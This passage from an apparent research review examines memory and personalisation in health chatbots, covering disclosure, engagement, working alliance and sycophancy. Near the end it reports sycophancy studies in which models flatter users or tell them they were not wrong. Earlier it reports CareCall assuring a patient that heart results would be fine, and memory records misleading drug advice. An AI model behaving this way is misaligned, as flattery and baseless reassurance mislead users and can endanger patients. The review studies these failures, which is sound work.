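After a user entered or returned to a crisis, 7.4% of advice turns were premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations. The rate was lower in calm stretches for the simulated versions of all 22 people. Aligned advice fell from 85.1% in calm stretches to 80.6% after a crisis. The researchers matched the stretches by topic, position and the user's most common state, so the assistant's general habits don't explain the whole difference. Some of it could still come from imperfect matching, since advice to a user who is rebuilding can never count as premature.

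Premature advice was most common when recovery stalled, that is, when the user returned to the crisis in obvious distress and then withdrew from the conversation. In these cases, 18.4% of advice turns were premature, compared with 10.1% when the user was making steady progress. For anxiety, the gap was much smaller (17.0% compared with 15.1%). Premature advice was least common (3.4%) with users who insisted they were fine but showed signs of lingering distress.

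Across all the simulations with a crisis, the premature rate was 20.8% when the user never mentioned the crisis again and 14.9% when they did. The assistant may judge people better when they talk about how they are. The difference may also partly reflect the scoring, because a user who says nothing about the crisis gives fewer signs of recovery and may still be scored as being in an early state weeks later. Ordinary advice about changing jobs would then count as premature.

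Lagging advice was a particular problem with anxiety. Of the advice to users who were ready for more, 41.6% was still aimed at an earlier stage when the user didn't return to the crisis, compared with 25.8% when they did. This difference wasn't statistically significant.

The assistant rarely said anything the clinicians considered harmful or unhelpful (1.8% of sessions), and 69% of sessions contained at least one thing they recommended. It much more often left out support they expected, and testing only for harmful replies would have missed nearly all of these omissions. When users came back to the crisis, the assistant left out expected support in 67% of sessions about anxiety, 38% about self-harm and 31% about suicidal thoughts. When they didn't, the figures ranged from 59% to 83%. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps.

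All 14,256 simulations are variations on 22 people, 18 of whom were under 35, so the study is smaller than it looks, and the researchers rightly analysed the results by person. Reviewers found simulated messages as true to the person as real ones (88% in both cases), but the crises were scripted, and nobody knows whether these 22 people would have reacted the same way. The researchers also chose how often recovery stalled, so the overall rates don't predict how often real users would get premature advice. They tested only one assistant model with one memory system, so ChatGPT or another large assistant could do better or worse.

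A third model, Llama 3.3-70B, assigned the labels. Two people checked 90 pieces of advice and agreed with its labels 71% of the time, so a figure like 7.4% is only approximate. The contrast with calm stretches is probably more reliable because the same model labelled both, unless it makes more mistakes when the conversation is emotional.

The study also didn't measure whether mistimed advice harms anyone. Suggesting therapy a week too early may just annoy someone, whereas the clinicians counted a missing behaviour as an omission only if its absence could leave the user at risk, so the omissions look like the more serious finding. Even so, the researchers don't recommend more intervention by default, because a check-in after a crisis could help prevent a relapse or be an unwelcome reminder. Once the person is calmer, a chatbot could ask whether they want it to bring the subject up again, on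 which day, and whom they would contact if things got worse before then.

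## What memory does to disclosure, trust and continued use

A chatbot can follow up only on what people tell it, and only while they keep answering. Developers expect memory to encourage people to disclose more and keep using the chatbot. The fairest test would give the same chatbot to similar people at the same time, with memory switched on for a randomly chosen half. Most of the evidence on health chatbots comes from weaker comparisons.

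### What people told CareCall

Jo and colleagues compared 66 people who used CareCall with memory with 81 who used it without. They studied each person's first ten weeks of calls, 1,252 in all, across four municipalities in two South Korean cities. In each city, one municipality used the old version without memory in spring 2022, and another used the version with memory that autumn.

The researchers labelled every exchange in the transcripts, each consisting of a question from the chatbot and the person's answer. They counted "I'm not feeling well" as a simple mention of health and "I still have some pain in my legs" as a detail. They counted information again each time someone repeated it, because a public officer would want to know that a person is still skipping meals.

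| What people said | Per 100 calls with memory | Per 100 calls without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Details of health problems | 59 | 27 |
| Details of treatment | 32 | 13 |
| Details of meals | 18 | 4 |
| Any mention of sleep | 33 | 50 |
| Details of sleep | 11 | 8 |
| Details of physical activity | 12 | 22 |
| Thanks or other appreciation | 88 | 50 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in details of sleep.

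The transcripts suggest how memory led people to say more about their health. Without memory, the chatbot kept asking a man who had mentioned back surgery whether he had any discomfort, and he kept answering that his back and legs hurt. A woman whose chatbot had memory said in her first call that her pains were hard to describe. When it later asked about her insomnia, she answered more fully, saying that she had had it for about 15 years and that her medication no longer worked. By the tenth call, she had also said that she needed a joint replacement and couldn't afford one.

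Sleep was one of the five topics CareCall remembered, yet people mentioned it less often when it had memory. This is partly because insomnia and sleeping pills were labelled as health problems or treatment rather than sleep. CareCall also limits calls to 15 exchanges, so a longer conversation about a bad knee leaves less room to discuss sleep or walks.

The developers had given health the highest priority in the sample conversations used for the extra training, so the new version may also have asked different questions. This may explain why people mentioned meals at a rate of 99 per 100 calls with memory and 67 without, since memory seems unlikely to have made them more comfortable talking about food.

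### Worn spines and blood pressure tablets

For some people with chronic conditions, memory made the calls more tiresome. The chatbot CareCall asked an 86-year-old woman about her back pain and told her she would feel better in no time. She replied that she was too old to get better. It kept asking about her back and her doctor in later calls, and she gave much the same answer each time. It also asked a person who had lost most of their teeth how their teeth were, as if the problem might improve. CareCall stops asking about a complaint once the person reports that it is over, but a chronic condition may never end. Jo and colleagues suggest asking instead how a lasting condition affects daily life and what helps.

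They also interviewed nine users of the version with memory, aged 61 to 81. Several were touched that the chatbot remembered their ailments. But one man found its question about which blood pressure medicine he took too personal, and he usually avoided such questions by saying he was doing all right. Memory may therefore have made him disclose less. Another man objected to any reminder that he had been ill. All nine came from one municipality, and officials who ran the service there helped to recruit them, so the interviews may under-represent people who disliked the service.

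### How far to trust the comparison

People were not randomly assigned to the two CareCall groups. Women made up 74% of the group with memory and 60% of the group without. The calls with memory also took place later in the year, when more people had heard of CareCall and, from November, of ChatGPT.

The biggest problem is probably that the memory group excludes 27 of the 93 otherwise eligible people because the chatbot never brought up a stored fact with them. CareCall can record a sore knee only if the person mentions it, so those 27 probably included many people who said little or had few complaints. Similar people stayed in the group without memory because they couldn't be filtered out in the same way. The memory group may therefore have shared more health detail partly because more of its members had ailments to talk about. Comparing all 93 with the 81 people in the group without memory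 would have been fairer, though it would have diluted any real effect.

Within the memory group, Jo and colleagues found that people gave 7.7% more details per call for each additional time the chatbot had brought up a stored fact. This analysis avoids comparing different municipalities, but people who had heard more of these reminders had usually also had more calls, and the analysis didn't separate the two. Someone who is opening up for other reasons also gives the chatbot more to remember.

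A specific question about someone's insomnia plausibly gets a fuller answer than "How are you feeling?", and the transcripts support this. The size of the effect is much less certain. A trial by Kirk and colleagues that assigned memory at random found mostly no effect.

### Feeling remembered and opening up

Repeated ratings from the same people can at least show which change came first. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students talked to a voice chatbot called InteLLA in ten daily sessions of about five minutes each. InteLLA retrieved passages from earlier conversations and began every session after the first by referring to the previous one.

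After every session, the students rated on 7-point scales how well InteLLA remembered and understood them, how comfortable they felt talking to it about personal matters, the quality of the conversation, their sense of familiarity and their enjoyment. The study therefore measured comfort with disclosure, not how much the students revealed.

The researchers used a lagged analysis, which tests whether one rating predicts a different rating in the next session. Suppose a student feels unusually well remembered on Tuesday. The analysis checks whether she is more comfortable on Wednesday than her usual comfort, her comfort on Tuesday and her number of sessions would predict. Accounting for her usual comfort keeps students who like everything about the chatbot from creating a link between the ratings. The analysis also accounts for Tuesday's comfort because comfort tends to carry over to the next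 day anyway.

Feeling remembered predicted greater comfort in the next session, with a modest coefficient of 0.165. Conversational quality was the strongest predictor of enjoyment in the same session, but it didn't significantly predict any other rating in the next session. Sumida and colleagues conclude that the feeling of being remembered carries over from one session to the next, while a chatbot has to provide a good conversation each time.

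The contrast may be weaker than this suggests. The estimated link between quality and comfort in the next session was 0.170, slightly larger than the one for memory, but too uncertain to be statistically significant. With only 24 students, the study can't show that memory carries over more than quality does. Students also barely distinguished memory from quality. The two scored 0.98 on a measure where 1 means that two scales can't be told apart, although changes from one session to the next were more distinct (0.75). One of the two memory questions asked whether the chatbot "understands me", and a student might well say yes to that after any good conversation.

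Feeling remembered also depended on more than the software, as students rated InteLLA's memory higher after sessions they had enjoyed or in which the chatbot had felt familiar. Someone who already likes a chatbot may notice more of the occasions when it remembers something.

Every student had the version with memory, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Comfort with disclosure rose by about 0.08 points per session, but people may grow more comfortable with any chatbot they talk to for ten days. A group that used InteLLA without memory would have helped to show whether memory contributed to the rise.

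The interviews suggest that memory lapses can damage a user's relationship with a chatbot. After InteLLA forgot the name of one student's cat and repeated earlier questions, the student treated the sessions more as speaking practice than as a relationship. The student might have been less disappointed if the chatbot had never seemed to remember the cat.

### Writing less but rating the help higher

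Researchers often use message length as a sign of openness, but people can write less for different reasons. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, tested PAIR, a chatbot that helps people manage everyday emotions. Of the 24 American adults who joined, 19 completed the 14-day study. In 1,093 sessions, participants described events by text or voice, rated their mood, had a short guided conversation and rated their mood again. PAIR's memory included an interview from the first day and a summary of up to 150 words, which it updated after each evening session.

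Participants' opening descriptions became 3.4% shorter per day, and what they wrote per turn became 4.3% shorter. Over the fortnight, they shrank by about 36% and 44% respectively. The average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

Some participants wrote less because they had learned how little they needed to tell PAIR. One tried to use as few words as possible without losing the context, and another kept the opening message short and waited for the follow-up questions. A third shared less because the advice had become repetitive. A clinician who saw only the falling word count couldn't tell which users were content and which one was losing interest.

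It is doubtful whether memory explains the higher ratings. Ten of the 19 participants described replies that felt personal, but 14 described generic or scripted ones. Twelve said PAIR had forgotten something. Two of them found it no longer knew what they had told it earlier the same day, possibly because it didn't update the summary until the evening. Nine said their corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them. One participant felt PAIR treated occasional activities from the first interview as daily habits.

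The rise of 0.2 points is small, and Quan and colleagues had no comparison group. One woman said she couldn't tell whether PAIR had improved or she had become better at talking to it. People who learn to work around a chatbot's weaknesses can rate it higher even if its memory hasn't improved.

### Whether people keep coming back

In the CareCall study, people answered about as often with memory as without it, averaging 8.72 and 8.35 calls respectively over the ten weeks. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than two of the first four calls, so the figures don't cover people who gave up at once. Calls with memory lasted longer, at 88 seconds compared with 75. CareCall ends calls early when people seem uninterested, so the extra time probably reflects some willingness to talk.

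PAIR's users averaged about four sessions a day, with no reliable change over the two weeks. But the study scheduled check-ins every morning and evening and paid people partly according to how many days they completed. Their usage therefore shows that they were willing to take part in a paid study, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have kept using PAIR on their own.

*Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026), published in JMIR Formative Research, cites far more impressive figures, but the original studies provide much weaker evidence for the benefits of memory than the paper suggests. Its introduction argues that health assistants with long-term memory tend to win more trust and engagement than those limited to single sessions. As evidence, it cites sessions that were 2.4 times as frequent and 3.8 times as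 long as with "nonmemory counterparts", an average of 33.3 sessions over eight weeks, and 103 sessions per user over 15 weeks.

The figures 2.4 and 3.8 come from *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), a trial by researchers linked to Limbic, which makes the app they tested. They recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression and randomly assigned them to two groups. Three fifths were meant to get Limbic's therapy app, which includes a chatbot, and the rest a digital workbook with the same exercises.

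The workbook was a set of static pages with no chatbot, so memory was only one of many differences between it and the app. Over six weeks, people opened the app 9.6 times on average and the workbook 3.9 times. They spent 61 minutes in the app and 16 in the workbook.

The 3.8 is the ratio of those total times, not of session lengths. People spent roughly six minutes per opening in the app and four in the workbook, a ratio of only about 1.5. The workbook figures may be slightly too low, because 10% of that group printed it and the researchers couldn't track its use on paper.

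The figure of 33.3 sessions comes from *Adherence and Engagement With a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Conversational Agent* (Sinha, Cheng and Kadaba, 2022). Two of its three authors worked for Wysa, which makes the chatbot. The study followed 51 patients at an American pain clinic who had been given Wysa for Chronic Pain free for eight weeks. It had no comparison group and didn't test memory.

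The app sent two notifications a day and offered conversations with human coaches, which counted as sessions. The standard deviation was 42 sessions, larger than the average, so a few heavy users probably pulled the average up. Half the patients were still returning after about 51 days, which is good for a health app. But Sinha and colleagues can't say whether the reminders, the coaches, the exercises or the chatbot kept them coming back.

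The 103 sessions come from Stein and Brooks's 2017 study of an automated weight-loss coach. The study was observational, so they didn't randomly assign people to a coach with or without memory. The introduction also cites work by Laban and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a social robot over time. As with InteLLA, people might have disclosed more anyway as they got used to the robot.

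### Longer calls with older patients

Sanz Ausin and colleagues analysed 4,415 phone calls between 4,189 American patients and a chatbot made by Hippocratic AI. The patients were 72 on average, and most had chronic conditions such as diabetes or heart disease. Eight of the nine authors worked for the company, which paid the ninth for the project.

Calls lasted 15.5 minutes on average, and each remembered fact the chatbot used in a call was associated with 2.47 more minutes of conversation. Among calls that the patient stayed on to the end, the difference was only 0.54 minutes per fact. The number of facts used was not significantly associated with how patients rated the call or whether they would recommend the service.

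The study is large but contains little information about memory. Patients had an average of 1.05 calls each, and the chatbot used a stored fact in only 250 calls, or 5.7%. The paper says that the chatbot can't use memories in a patient's first call, but the data include only 226 repeat calls. Unless there is an error in the count, at least 24 of the 250 calls must have followed earlier calls that are missing from the data.

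A long call also gives the chatbot more chances to mention something it remembers. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the result. They point out that the chatbot formed its memories before the call began, and that calls with more remembered facts were longer even among the 250 that used any. Neither point rules out the explanation, because a longer call could still give the chatbot time to mention more of its existing memories. The result for the 250 calls also contains a mistake, since the estimate of 1.83 minutes per fact lies outside its own confidence interval of 3.14 to 5.73.

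Comparing calls with and without memories also mostly means comparing returning callers with first-time callers. People who agree to talk to a chatbot again may be more talkative or have more to discuss. To address this, the researchers suggest switching memory on or off for patients at random.

The satisfaction result is also inconclusive. The chatbot asked for ratings only at the end of completed calls, so it collected none from the half of calls in which the patient hung up early. The data included 2,162 completed calls from 2,155 patients, so very few people could have rated it more than once. Memory may have had no effect on satisfaction, or the study may have been unable to detect one.

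The researchers also couldn't check whether the memories the chatbot used were accurate or clinically relevant. Some patients may have stayed on the line to correct what it had remembered about their tablets.

### Whether trust matched reliability

Trust in a chatbot is useful when people rely on its correct answers and doubt its wrong ones, but none of these studies tested whether they did. Sumida and colleagues didn't measure trust. Jo and colleagues counted expressions of thanks, which show that people liked being asked but not that they judged the chatbot accurately.

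McFadyen and colleagues asked people how far they trusted wellbeing apps that use AI. Over the six weeks, trust rose in the app group but not in the workbook group. The app group's symptoms improved no more than the workbook group's, so better results can't explain the difference. Becoming familiar with the app may have reassured people, and reasonably so, since they reported no more adverse events than the workbook group. But the question was about AI apps in general, so someone who has used one carefully built app may now trust a worse one.

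PAIR's software estimated participants' moods from what they wrote, and Quan and colleagues compared the estimates with participants' own ratings. How well understood participants felt was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the estimates (correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.10). Participants never saw the estimates, so they were judging the conversation, especially whether PAIR asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. One participant said PAIR had told them what they wanted to hear, and later had doubts about the behaviour it had endorsed.

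CareCall sometimes offered reassurance that it had no basis for. One woman complained in her first call that she didn't want to talk to a robot. In her fourth call, the chatbot remembered her irregular heartbeat and asked about it, and she said she was waiting for a check-up the next day. It told her not to worry because the results would be fine. She thanked it, and in later calls she told it about her back pain and trouble sleeping. Remembering her heart condition probably helped to win her over.

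Users may also miss errors in the chatbot's memory. None of the CareCall interviewees who recalled the chatbot bringing up something from the past had noticed a factual mistake. The researchers did find a couple of speech recognition errors in the call transcripts, such as "stomachache" for "toothache", but couldn't tell how such errors affect disclosure. A trial could plant harmless mistakes in the stored notes and test whether people who feel the chatbot remembers them well are less likely to catch them.

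### Whether more use meant better health

The clearest evidence comes from a trial by McFadyen and colleagues, though it isn't about memory. People given the app spent almost four times as long on it as the other group spent on a workbook. Both groups' health improved by about the same amount, although the researchers had expected the app to do better. On a 21-point anxiety scale, scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook. On a 27-point depression scale, they fell by 2.7 in both groups. The differences in the rate of improvement weren't statistically significant, and the results for sleep and everyday functioning were similar.

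Within each group, people who spent more time on the material improved faster. That may mean the exercises work, but people who are starting to feel better may also find it easier to keep going. App users who chose to do more of the guided therapy sessions had larger falls in anxiety, though not in depression, but this may also reflect differences between the people who chose more sessions and those who chose fewer. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either group would have improved without treatment.

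The other studies provide even less evidence about health. Participants' mood rose by about half a point on a 9-point scale during a session with PAIR, but writing in a diary might have done the same. Jo and colleagues didn't measure health, and they didn't check whether anyone helped the woman who couldn't afford a joint replacement.

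## Personalised advice, a personal manner and whether the bond improves health

A chatbot can personalise its advice, for instance by suggesting a walk at the time of day when someone usually manages one. It can also personalise its manner, by using their first name, joking with them or making up stories about its weekend. Products often combine the two, but needn't. A well-timed reminder can help someone who feels nothing for the chatbot. Friendly chat may make a lonely afternoon more pleasant, but it will probably lower someone's blood pressure only if it changes their behaviour.

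### How a system learns which prompt works

Many chatbots tailor their prompts with fixed rules, like those that adjust Wysa's check-ins. Software can also learn from how each person responds. Suppose the man with the bad knee should do physiotherapy exercises every day, and the software can send him either a plain reminder or one that mentions his goal of climbing the stairs without pain. Each day, it goes through four steps:

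1. It observes his state, in this case whether he rates his pain as mild or bad.
2. It chooses a message, usually the one with the highest estimated chance of success in that state.
3. It measures his response, which is 1 if he reports doing the exercises within two hours and 0 if he doesn't.
4. It updates its estimate for that message in that state.

The update can be very simple:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (response − old estimate)

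The part in brackets is how far off the estimate was. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the software corrects with each update. In this invented example, α is 0.2 and every estimate starts at 0.50.

| Day | Pain | Message | Response | Estimate for that message and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild | Plain | 0 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| 2 | Mild | Goal | 1 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
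| 3 | Bad | Goal | 0 | 0.50 → 0.40 |
| 4 | Mild | Goal | 1 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| 5 | Mild | Plain | 1 | 0.40 → 0.52 |

On day 5, the software sends the plain reminder even though the goal reminder has a higher estimate. It needs to pick the lower-rated message at random now and then, or one unlucky evening could rule out a good message for months. After five days, the estimates for days with mild pain are 0.68 for the goal reminder and 0.52 for the plain one, but this difference rests on a single day's exercises.

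With α fixed at 0.2, each response loses a fifth of its weight at every later update. After ten more updates, it makes up about 2% of the estimate. The software can therefore adjust when his routine changes, but a few odd days can also skew its estimate.

High estimates don't prove that the messages help. If he does his exercises on 65% of mild days without any reminder, a message with an estimate of 0.68 adds only about three percentage points. The software should therefore include sending no message among the options it tests.

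The response that the software counts as a success also matters. Golbus and colleagues tested notifications that got people to open the app but not to walk more, so software that counted opening the app as a success would have learned to send more of them.

A good response to advice does not make the advice safe either. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how stored memories can mislead assistants, includes a user for whom ibuprofen has always stopped migraines. An assistant that relies on this record may recommend the drug again without checking what else the person now takes. A clinician should probably approve the list of messages that a health chatbot can choose from.

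### Whether learned prompts improve health

Tailoring seems to help people keep using health apps. *Development of "LvL UP 1.0"*, which describes a lifestyle app with a chatbot, reviews research on apps for preventing and managing chronic disease. It found better long-term use with tailored content and individualised reminders, and also with stable software and support from a person.

Some evidence suggests that tailored messages can also improve health behaviour. In the REINFORCE trial, Lauffenburger and colleagues (2024) tested text messages in 60 adults with poorly controlled diabetes. Electronic pill bottles recorded when people took their medication, and software adjusted the content of the messages to what each person had responded to. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in a group that received no messages (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1).

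The messages as a whole probably helped, though the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The trial can't show that the learning helped, because the same texts in random order might have worked just as well. Learning is useful only if the message that gets people to walk more varies by person or situation.

### A month with Laura

In 2005, Bickmore and Picard reported the founding experiment on a chatbot's manner, a trial of Laura, the animated exercise adviser. They kept the exercise advice the same and changed how Laura behaved. They randomly assigned 101 people, most of them young adults, to three groups. Everyone recorded their activity and received a pedometer and educational material. Two groups also talked to Laura on a home computer for about ten minutes a day over a month, choosing their replies from menus.

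For one of these groups, Laura made small talk, joked, responded to bad news with sympathy, asked about the time since the last session and appeared closer on the screen. For the other, it kept to exercise and addressed people more formally. The difference clearly affected how people felt:

| Measure | Warm Laura | Formal Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond near the end of the month, out of 7 | 4.64 | 4.33 |
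| Liking for Laura, out of 7 | 5.21 | 4.61 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, out of 4 | 2.52 | 2.04 |
| Chose the farewell "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over "Bye" | 69% | 35% |

All four differences were statistically significant, although the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to confirm an expected result. Agreement with Laura on goals and tasks was not significantly higher in the warm group. Three people from that group pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

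The warm manner had no detectable effect on exercise. In the last nine days of the programme, people with the warm Laura and people with the formal one both averaged 6.2 days a week with at least 30 minutes of activity. The group without Laura averaged 5.3 days, which was not significantly lower.

Among the 45 least active participants, those who used either version of Laura reached the target on 5.7 days a week, compared with 3.4 for those who used neither. Talking about exercise every day may have helped inactive people, whether or not Laura was friendly. However, the researchers decided to analyse this subgroup only after the trial had started, and it was too small to rule out a modest benefit from friendliness.

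Two weeks after the conversations stopped, 63% of those who completed the study were at or below their original level of activity. Activity fell most steeply in the warm group. Bickmore and Picard suggested gradually spacing out the sessions before ending them, but also wondered whether people would ever need to stop using such a cheap system.

*Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, an interdisciplinary review, also describes a two-month trial of the exercise adviser with 21 older adults. They became more active, but their loneliness didn't fall significantly. The review found only six randomised trials of effects on behaviour. Most of the other studies it covered described prototypes or design concepts, or tested usability.

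### Varied dialogue and an invented life story

Laura's users complained that it repeated itself, and some said this put them off exercising. Bickmore, Schulman and Yin later tested whether variety would help. Over several months, 24 adults aged 55 to 75 talked to an animated exercise counsellor. One version varied its wording, the order of topics and the background on the screen, while the other praised people in exactly the same words every time. Partway through, after six people had dropped out, the researchers switched each remaining participant to the other version.

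People talked to the varied counsellor on more days and more often said they strongly wanted to continue. But they walked an estimated 848 more steps a day with the repetitive one, although this advantage shrank because their step counts fell faster with it.

In a second experiment, 26 adults heard the counsellor tell stories about a human life, either as its own or as a friend's. Those who heard the stories in the first person enjoyed them more and talked to the counsellor on more days. They didn't rate it as more dishonest, although a computer character can't have had the life it described. But they walked less than the people who heard about the friend.

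The researchers suggested that people might take advice less seriously from a more entertaining counsellor, or that identical feedback might be better at building a habit. The difference could also be due to chance, especially in the second experiment, where a few keen walkers in a group of 13 could have produced it. Even so, neither experiment gives much reason to think that a more engaging character gets people to exercise more.

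*Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise and Sun Protection* (Sillice, Morokoff and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of Project RAISE, a much larger test of an animated adviser, with 1,354 American adults who weren't exercising regularly or protecting themselves from the sun. Over 12 months, people with the adviser viewed about seven sessions on average, while people with a similar online programme but no adviser viewed two or three. At the end, 16.6% of the adviser group met the physical activity guideline, compared with 16% of the online-only group and 14% of the control group.

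In interviews, 22 of 34 users said the adviser was important in helping them change their exercise, sun protection or both. The interviewers had invited only people who had completed the programme and follow-up surveys, and most of those invited didn't take part. Almost as many people reached the exercise guideline without the adviser, though users who started exercising that year may well credit it.

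### Choosing a role

A chatbot can present itself as a doctor, a fellow patient or a clinic. Nißen and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, compared four such roles with 251 German-speaking adults. All four versions offered the same fictitious coaching programme for changing one's personality:

- The institution spoke for a university department and avoided addressing people directly.
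- The expert was "Dr. Change", who used formal language and professional terms.
- The peer claimed to have taken the programme and used first names, jokes and emojis.
- The "dialogical self" spoke as if the person were talking to themselves, and could use their photo.

Among the 202 people randomly assigned to one of the chatbot's roles, the role made no significant overall difference to closeness, bond or the wish to use the chatbot. But people under 40 gave higher ratings to the institution and the expert, while older people preferred the peer and the dialogical self.

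Many designers would guess the opposite, so this finding is a reason not to assume that young users want a chatty friend. But it isn't a good reason to assign roles by age, because each person spent only about 16 minutes with the chatbot, in a script that covered the first two days and the last day of an imaginary programme. Users who like a jokey peer at first may find it tiresome by the sixth week.

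The other 49 people chose a role themselves. Those who picked the peer rated their bond with it at 5.28, compared with 4.54 among people who were assigned it. Having a choice may have strengthened the bond, but people who like the idea of a peer are also more likely to pick one. Offering a choice still seems sensible and does little harm.

Some users may care less about a chatbot's personality than about whether it uses what they tell it. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, researchers tested a stress-management chatbot on themselves for four weeks. They grew frustrated with repeatedly recording their moods to no apparent effect. They rarely wanted more empathy, but would have liked the chatbot to mention an earlier session or summarise a recurring pattern.

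People may also grow close to a chatbot without personalised replies. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, how close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

### Whether the bond predicts recovery

People report bonds with therapy chatbots. Nißen and colleagues cite a survey of 36,070 Woebot users, which found that a working alliance can form within five days. Alison Darcy, who founded the company that makes Woebot, led the survey. People who disliked the chatbot and left in the first few days had no chance to answer, and the survey didn't test whether a stronger bond led to better health.

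Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, describe a study in which patients dependent on cocaine rated their alliance with both their counsellor and a computerised course of cognitive behavioural therapy. Their ratings of agreement on goals and tasks were about the same for both, but they rated their bond with the program as weaker.

In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 117 adults with cancer to find out which part of the alliance matters for health. All used CanRelax, an app with relaxation and mindfulness exercises and a scripted chatbot called Lumy. Lumy coached them each week, taking account of earlier sessions, and every two weeks they set a goal for how often to practise. They rated the alliance from 1 to 5 after four weeks and their distress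 after ten weeks.

The table gives partial correlations, adjusted for people's initial distress, age, sex and expectations of the app. A negative value means that people with a stronger alliance tended to have less distress later.

| Part of the alliance | Average rating | Correlation with later distress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
| Goals | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
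| Tasks | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Overall | 3.43 | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |

Agreement on goals and tasks predicted lower distress, while the bond didn't do so reliably. The link is weak in any case. Squaring the overall correlation gives the share of the remaining variation in distress that goes with the alliance, which is about 3%. (The paper puts it at about 5%.)

The three intervals also overlap too much for the study to establish that goals and tasks matter more than the bond. Many people gave the bond the highest possible rating, which left little variation to compare with their distress. Still, Schläpfer and colleagues cite several other studies of digital treatments with the same pattern. The pattern would also fit the results of Laura's trial, where warmth strengthened the bond but didn't increase exercise or agreement on tasks.

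### Why the link can run either way

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the alliance improved people's health. Suppose two women start using CanRelax with distress scores of 20. One finishes chemotherapy in the second week. By week 4 her score is 12, and she feels positive about almost everything, including the chatbot, Lumy. The other woman's score is still 20, and she finds Lumy's encouragement irritating. Neither score changes after that.

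At week 10, the woman who gave Lumy the higher rating has less distress, although the chatbot helped neither of them. Adjusting for initial distress doesn't remove this difference, because both women started with the same score. The analysis would also have to adjust for distress in week 4, when they rated the alliance. Schläpfer and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger bond may result from early improvement.

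The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A man who is getting worse may talk to the chatbot every night and come to feel very close to it. Even if he would be worse off without it, a study could find that people with stronger bonds have more distress.

A third factor may affect both the bond and recovery. Hoffman, Flom and colleagues (2023), in *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention*, sorted 202 Woebot users by how much they used the chatbot and how they rated it. Several of the researchers worked for Woebot's maker. The 63 people who rated the chatbot most favourably, including on alliance, used it least, but their depression and stress fell more than those of typical users.

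A good relationship with the chatbot may not be why these people did well after only a few sessions. They had also scored higher on resilience, the ability to recover from setbacks, before they used Woebot. Some of the ratings came from the eighth week, when people already knew whether they felt better. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of them would have improved anyway.

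### What trials of therapy chatbots add

Randomised trials can at least test whether a chatbot as a whole helps. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the best-known trials of a language-model therapist, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health symptoms to either four weeks' access to a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Users spent more than six hours with Therabot on average and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with human therapists.

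This result is encouraging, and the difference is larger than McFadyen and colleagues found with Limbic's app. But McFadyen's team compared the app with a workbook of the same exercises, while people on Therabot's waiting list had nothing new to try. People who finally get help may feel better partly because they expect to. The two results are compatible if therapy exercises help and a chatbot adds little to them, although the chatbots and participants also differed.

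Neither trial can show what the bond contributed, because the researchers didn't vary it separately from the treatment. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, compared chatbots with different features across studies. Emotional responsiveness was more consistently associated with continued use than with fewer symptoms. Depth of dialogue had the clearest potential link to improvement. These comparisons were exploratory, because chatbots that differ in warmth usually differ in many other ways.

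People may benefit from a human relationship partly because they know someone will notice whether they did what they agreed to. Grekin and colleagues describe a weight-loss trial in which people used the same website with automated feedback, with emails from a human counsellor or with neither. Both kinds of feedback had led to similar weight loss after three months, but people with the human counsellor had lost more after six. The automated feedback was primitive by current standards, so a modern chatbot might hold people's attention for longer, but they would still find it hard to feel embarrassed in front of it if they didn't do what they had agreed to.

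To better test whether the bond improves health, researchers could randomly assign people to a warm or a plain version of the same therapy chatbot and measure their symptoms months later. Bickmore and Picard ran a similar study on exercise, and Kirk and colleagues have since varied how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship, though not as part of a treatment.

### How personalisation turns into sycophancy

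In an early experiment that Grekin and colleagues describe, a computer praised people's suggestions in a guessing game. Those who knew that the praise had nothing to do with their suggestions still felt better and rated the computer more highly than people who got neutral messages. Flattery is therefore an easy way to build a strong bond between a chatbot and its users.

A model that receives someone's stored opinions and self-image is more likely to write flattering replies that match both. *PersistBench* counts this as a failure when the answer should be neutral and factual.

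Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, asking about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts from an online forum, each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten cases. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

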